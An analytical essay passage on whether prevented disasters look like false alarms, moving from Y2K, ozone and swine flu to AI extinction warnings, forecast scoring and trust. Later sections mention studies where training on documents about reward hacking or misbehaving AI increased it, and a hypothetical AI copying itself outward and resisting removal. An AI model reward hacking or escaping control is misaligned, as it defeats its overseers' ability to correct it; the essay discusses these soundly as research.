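Quiggin attributes the overspending to managers' incentives. A manager who recommended waiting would gain little if he was right and might face blame or a lawsuit if anything broke, whereas one who recommended checking everything was safe because he could always attribute a quiet January to the checks. Phillimore and Davison (2002), in *A precautionary tale*, see the episode as an unexpected case of the precautionary principle, championed by the same governments and corporations that routinely opposed it on global warming. As Slate summarises their reasons, Y2K had a fixed date after which it would be over, and it affected an industry used to rapid change. The episode is awkward for Dupuy because people spent hundreds of billions of dollars to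 prevent a catastrophe that had never happened before, without first having to regard it as fated.

None of this settled the matter for the public. Thomas (2017), who led international Y2K services at the consultancy Deloitte & Touche for several years, recalls a growing feeling afterwards that the problem had been a myth or a scam by greedy consultants. Twenty-five years after Y2K, Quiggin found that hardly anyone on either side had changed their mind.

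### The ozone layer and the 1976 swine flu

The ozone layer is a much clearer case. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a deep loss of ozone over Antarctica each spring, and two years later governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to limit the gases. Instruments had therefore measured the damage before the treaty.

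In 2009, Paul Newman and colleagues simulated the "world avoided", in which emissions of ozone-destroying substances had kept growing by 3% a year. In their model, the world lost 17% of its ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065, compared with 1980, and the ultraviolet light that causes sunburn more than doubled in the northern mid-latitude summer. The United Nations' 2022 assessment expected the actual ozone layer to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the globe, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. A sceptic can question the 3%, since industry might have moved away from these substances without a treaty, but the chemistry is much harder to question because scientists have tested it against the ozone hole that did form. Nobody has a comparable model of an economy that left the Y2K bug unrepaired.

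The American swine flu campaign of 1976 was a false alarm. Early that year, a new influenza virus infected about 230 soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey and killed one. Officials feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic, and in March President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country. Vaccinations began in October. More than 40 million people had received the vaccine by December, when the government suspended the campaign because of reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. The vaccine caused roughly one additional case of the syndrome for every 100,000 people vaccinated.

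The feared epidemic never came, but not because of the vaccine. The virus had stopped spreading at Fort Dix in February, about eight months before the first injections, and it did not cause an epidemic in countries that had no mass vaccination. The order of events is evidence of a false alarm here, as the laggards are for Y2K. The officials were not necessarily foolish in March, because they could not know then that the virus had gone for good.

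### Do voters reward prevention?

If successful prevention looks useless in retrospect, as Dupuy remarks, politicians should gain little from it. The best-known evidence comes from Healy and Malhotra's *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009). They combined election results, disaster damage and federal spending for the 3,141 counties of the United States, excluding Alaska, over the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They separated spending on relief after a disaster from spending on preparedness, such as flood control. Their model compared each county with itself over time, so that its usual politics would not distort the result, and allowed for national swings.

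Raising disaster relief from $1 to $10 per person in a county increased the vote share of the president's party there by about 0.77 percentage points, and each additional vote cost about $27,000. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote, whether the government spent the money before the current election or the previous one. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimate that a dollar of preparedness prevented, on average, about $7 of damage within one election cycle and $15 in the long run. The next dollar would probably prevent less, because governments tend to fund the most urgent projects first. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

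These results fit Dupuy's remark, but they may also just show that voters like receiving money. Voters rewarded only the relief that went directly to individuals, such as payments to farmers for lost crops. Relief for collective purposes, such as clearing debris, won no votes, although everyone could see that the disaster had been real. Only 0.4% of preparedness spending went to individuals, so the data can't show which explanation is right.

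Surveys also suggest that voters value prevention more than election results imply. *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) reports a 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, in which 69% said the government should put prevention first and 20% said relief. Respondents also rated imaginary governors who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for prevention or relief, or had declined to do so. Spending more on prevention helped a governor 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief. Because people may support prevention more in surveys than when they vote, the paper also examines state referendums on disaster preparedness since 1990. Voters approved 82% of the eleven that legislatures had put on the ballot, compared with 75% of all referendums that legislatures proposed.

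The two findings are compatible if voters would reward prevention but seldom hear of it. Legislators may contribute to this. *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, the 2035 Initiative's summary of research by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, reports that they typically believe the public cares more about relief. There is also tentative evidence that voters reward prevention when they know about it. In the late 1990s, a federal programme called Project Impact worked openly with businesses and local leaders in 57 communities to prepare for disasters. The Democrats, who held the presidency, did 1.9 percentage points better in the counties involved between 1996 and 2000 than elsewhere, although Healy and Malhotra caution that other differences between the counties could account for this.

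Gilens and colleagues told their respondents what each governor had spent. Real voters have to find that out and then estimate how much worse things would have been without the spending. Healy and Malhotra list the difficulty of that estimate as one possible reason preparedness wins no votes, but they report no test of it, so Dupuy's explanation remains open.

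## Do warnings about AI lose credibility when nothing happens?

Dupuy wrote about dangerous machines long before today's AI systems existed, but the argument over whether AI warnings are false alarms has mostly been made by others. According to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Advisory Board* page, his book *The Mechanization of the Mind* traces artificial intelligence back to the founders of cybernetics, the post-war science of control in machines and living things. In his lecture *The Ethics of Technology before the Apocalypse*, Dupuy (2005) recalls the mathematician John von Neumann's prophecy that the builders of automata would soon find themselves helpless. In another essay, Dupuy cites the astronomer Martin Rees, who gave humanity no better than even odds of surviving the twenty-first century, and the computer scientist Bill Joy. Joy's *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000) had warned that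 robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology were threatening to make humans an endangered species.

### "The new Y2K"

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had just left the AI company Anthropic, wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, agreed and put the risk above 10% within ten years. His post had 37 million views. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accepts that they are sincere but thinks they are wrong. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), he objects that nobody has explained in convincing detail how a superintelligent machine with a motive to take over would manage to kill everyone.

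Other commentators compared warnings about AI to earlier warnings, such as those about Y2K. Strom (2026) did so in the headline of *The AI Doom Is Y2K, Climate Change, and COVID Rolled Up*, and Smith (2026) did the same in November in *The A.I. scare is the new Y2K, a new perspective*. Willies (2026) had made the comparison more carefully in August, before the wave of warnings, in *The AI Scare Is Y2K on Steroids*. He accepts that the Y2K bug was real, but says that fear of it created a spending frenzy and that corporations are now profiting from anxiety about AI in the same way.

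Willies is closer to the evidence than people who use "Y2K" to mean a danger that never existed. But the comparison with AI fails because programmers knew what was wrong with two-digit years, how to fix them and when the fault would occur. With AI, there is no date after which everyone can relax, and nobody has a comparable fix for systems more capable than people. Hubinger wrote in the same post that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for keeping such systems under control.

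Some critics cite panics older than Y2K. Kitson (2026), in *Don't panic! It's always been like this!*, recalls that newspapers in the 1940s called the first electronic computers "the controlled monster" and warned that the monster might soon be in control. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls AI the latest in a series of panics that all proved wrong, citing a magazine that announced an age of famine in 1964. That example may be a poor one, because governments and foundations spent heavily in the 1960s on better wheat and rice. This spending may have averted some of the predicted famine, though the prediction may also have been exaggerated.

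Many of the older scares were also about much smaller dangers. Victorian doctors speculated that the jolting of trains drove passengers mad, and New Yorkers in the 1880s feared overhead electric wires after several people had been electrocuted, but neither group seems to have thought humanity was at risk. In 2008 a man in Hawaii sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, because he believed it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists could answer that they had checked and agreed the collider was safe, whereas AI researchers have not reached any such agreement about AI.

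Ball (2026) complains more specifically, in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, that most predictions by people who work in AI have been wrong. This would count against warnings of catastrophe only if the wrong predictions included catastrophes that should have happened by now, and such cases are hard to find. For example, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, said in 2023 that AI smarter than people would arrive in five to twenty years, so his prediction can't be proved wrong before 2043.

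Someone can want a safety test for a model without expecting the model to cause a disaster, but critics often cite proposals for regulation as failed predictions. Even so, some of these proposals were easy to mock. In 2023 The Future Society, a non-profit, defined a category of models that could pose an existential risk if seriously misaligned, and set its lower limit at 10²³ computing operations. Developers had already released models above that limit.

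### Mueller and the 10% forecast

The political scientist John Mueller makes a sharper objection in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (2026), which lists a century of failed prophecies. H. G. Wells wrote in the 1940s that the end of everything we call life "cannot be evaded". In 1979 the political scientist Hans Morgenthau declared that the world was moving towards nuclear war and that he did not believe anything could prevent it. Mueller thinks this remark made Morgenthau less credible as the years went by. Mueller finds today's alarmists "more cagey", because if humanity is still here in ten years, those who gave a 10% risk can say they were "90 percent right".

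A forecast of 10% can only be judged better or worse than another forecast. Suppose one forecaster gives a 10% chance of catastrophe this decade, another gives 1%, and a reader starts out thinking each is equally likely to be right. The first forecaster expects a quiet decade with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.99. After a quiet decade, the probability that the first was right falls from 50% to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.99), or about 48%. The table repeats the calculation for forecasters who gave higher probabilities, each compared with the same 1% forecast.

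| Forecast risk for the decade | Probability that this forecaster was right, after a quiet decade |
|---|---|
| 10% | 48% |
| 50% | 34% |
| 90% | 9% |
| 99% | 1% |

Mueller is therefore right that the 10% forecaster is unlikely to be refuted. If both forecasters repeated their numbers every ten years, it would take 31 decades in which nothing happened to bring the probability that the 10% forecaster is right below 5%. Rees's even odds for the century come to about 7% per decade if the risk is constant, so his forecast is just as hard to refute. But this is true of any forecast that gives a small probability, including the 1% forecast. It is no sign of bad faith, because someone who believes the risk is 10% can't honestly give another number. Forecasts like Morgenthau's are easy to refute because they claim so much.

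A decade without disaster can be slight evidence against a warning of extinction, but nobody would survive to confirm a correct one. Any list of past extinction warnings will therefore contain only warnings that did not come true, however well founded they were. This does not excuse every warning on Mueller's list. He quotes a British prime minister who warned after the First World War that the next war would wipe out European civilisation. The Second World War killed tens of millions of people, but European civilisation survived, and people could see that the warning had been wrong.

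Mueller also agrees with a *New York Times* editorial that "Human society can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to." This complicates his list, because if fear of nuclear war helped to make governments careful, some of his prophets were wrong for the same reason as Jonah, whose prediction failed because people heeded it. Mueller does not say how much of the calm came from restraint and how much from alarmists having exaggerated the danger.

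### When can the paradox excuse an AI warning?

Someone who warned of a harm that never came can appeal to the paradox only if people heeded the warning and their response could plausibly have prevented the harm. Otherwise the warner would have an excuse whether or not anyone had listened.

The best-known AI warning fails the first condition. In an open letter in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, called for an immediate six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil 2026), a review of 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI, recounts that the letter warned of nonhuman minds that "might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". Developers did not pause, so if the letter had predicted a catastrophe by 2026, the institute could not now claim to have prevented it.

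The letter made no such prediction, and the word "eventually" sets no deadline. Calm after an ignored warning is strong evidence of a false alarm only if a real threat would probably have struck by now. If a real threat had just a 5% chance of striking in the first three years, three quiet years would lower the probability that the threat was real from 50% to 49%. The critics therefore haven't refuted the letter, though the calm is no evidence for it either.

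The warnings of 2023 had some political effect. Bareis and colleagues note that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated one of them to the European Parliament that September, and that campaigners helped draft a California bill requiring safety tests, which the governor vetoed. Anyone who credits these efforts with preventing a disaster would have to name something dangerous that a developer would otherwise have built or released.

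In October 2026, the evaluation group METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, in which models pursue aims their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. If so, the paradox cannot explain why nothing terrible has happened. Sceptics also have little reason for comfort, since a safety record that depends on limited ability is weak evidence that more capable models will be safe.

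### A warning about encryption

A case from December 2026 may meet both conditions. On 2 December the US National Security Agency called for an immediate move to post-quantum cryptography, encryption methods that should withstand quantum computers. Three days later Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI that gave part of the reason. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the public faced no immediate threat and the post-quantum standards were not affected. They also brought forward their own switch to those standards by several years, to the first half of 2027.

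Outsiders have to take much of this on trust because the companies are withholding their methods and have not named the algorithms. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*, quotes Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed and wrote, "No, we can't give you all the details yet." Prince advised organisations to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography, which protect web traffic and online banking, could be at risk. The Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a common form of RSA. Britain's cybersecurity agency has given some outside confirmation, judging the discovery new and valid after a briefing from the Americans, according to the news site The Record.

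If everyone switches in time, there may be no visible harm, but this warning should still be easier to check afterwards than the one about Y2K. Repairing a program removed the evidence that it had been faulty. The companies say the new weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they will still be there after the switch. Once it is safe to publish them, any competent cryptographer can check whether they are real.

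The companies could make this easier by publishing a digital fingerprint of their findings now. It would not reveal the findings, but they could later use it to prove what they knew in December 2026. It will be harder to establish whether an attacker would have found the weaknesses before the ordinary switch. Organisations that are slow to switch will provide some evidence, although spies who can read their messages will have good reason to keep quiet.

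### Do false alarms cost trust?

Research on tornado warnings only partly supports the idea that false alarms make the public stop listening, which people who accuse AI researchers of crying wolf usually assume. About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, so researchers have many cases to study.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared tornadoes in areas with different false-alarm rates, controlling for other differences. When the rate was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12–29% higher and expected injuries 14–32% higher. However, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, used four surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States and found that a county's actual false-alarm rate did not predict whether residents took protective action. Residents generally thought the warnings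 were more accurate than they were. Death counts are more reliable evidence than survey answers, but they measure trust less directly.

*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) suggests that the wording of a warning also matters. In its experiment, participants decided night after night whether to salt a town's roads, with advice that was sometimes wrong. False alarms made them less willing to follow the advice, but they followed it more often and made better decisions when the forecast included the probability of freezing.

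None of this applies neatly to AI, because a tornado warning is over within an hour or so and people who live with tornadoes hear many of them, whereas warnings of an AI catastrophe can go unresolved for decades. The public may instead judge AI warnings by other people's predictions of disaster, as Mueller does when he sets Hubinger's 10% beside Morgenthau's certainty, and a careful forecaster can then lose trust because others were wrong.

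### Can warnings about AI fulfil themselves?

A warning about AI could also do harm if people believe it. Marcus claims that whenever "Doomers" announce that AI will kill everyone, venture capitalists put in billions more. Pitcher (2026), in *AI alarmism is all too human*, suspects that the industry spreads scare stories to attract this investment. Neither offers evidence that the warnings caused the investment, and the money AI companies might earn is a more obvious motive for investors.

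The founding of OpenAI is better evidence. In 2014, Elon Musk called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat". In May 2015, in an email later made public in a lawsuit, Sam Altman told him that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. They and others founded OpenAI that December. Fear of the technology therefore helped to create one of the main competitors in the race to build it. We don't know whether the race will end in the disaster they feared, so this is at most the first half of a self-fulfilling prophecy.

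Warnings might also influence AI systems directly. Language models are trained on text that includes stories and essays in which AI turns on its makers, and a model might learn from them how an AI is supposed to behave. Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this idea in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. They trained models on invented documents that discussed an AI's tendency to cheat on its tasks but did not demonstrate how to do it. The models then cheated more, although the kind of further training companies normally use removed the most severe behaviour.

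In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice and colleagues (2026) built models with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Adding documents about misbehaving AI to the first stage of training made the models choose misaligned actions more often, while adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced the misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these effects but did not remove them.

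Both experiments used large amounts of specially written text, so they do not show that a newspaper column or an open letter makes any real system more dangerous. They also point to a remedy that does not require anyone to stop giving warnings. Developers can leave the gloomiest material out of their training data or add better examples, while people, who need the warnings to decide what to do, can go on reading them.

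### How to make a warning checkable

Bareis and colleagues argue that people can't prove or disprove the futures described in the debate on existential risk from AI, only judge how plausible they are. They also cite the philosopher Alfred Nordmann's complaint about a "radical foreshortening of the conditional", in which a speculative "if" soon turns into a demand for action now. Both criticisms apply to many AI warnings, but forecasters can address them.

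People who warn about AI can begin by making their forecasts conditional. Hubinger gave a probability and a period, which is more than most people do, but he does not say in his post whether he allowed for new laws or better safety research in the 10%. If he did, the figure already includes some of the response to his warning. Two probabilities would be more useful, one if the world carries on as before and one if it takes a named precaution. The difference between them is how much the forecaster thinks the precaution would reduce the risk. If governments then adopt the precaution, everyone knows that the second number applies.

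Intermediate events can help show which forecaster is more credible while people are still alive to take notice. Suppose the 10% forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that, by the end of 2028, some AI system will copy itself to outside computers and resist removal for a month, while the 1% forecaster puts the chance at 20%. For someone who starts with even odds between the two, the odds move to 80:20 in favor of the 10% forecaster if it happens, and 80:20 in favor of the 1% forecaster if it doesn't. A whole quiet decade would move them only to 52:48 in favor of the 1% forecaster.

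Precautions can suppress such signs too, so the choice of sign matters. A developer that blocks a model's every escape attempt would learn more by also testing the model in a sealed environment with the safeguards off, and by recording beforehand what each side expects to see. A dangerous result in that test would be evidence of a real threat, even if the safeguards then worked perfectly and the public never noticed anything.
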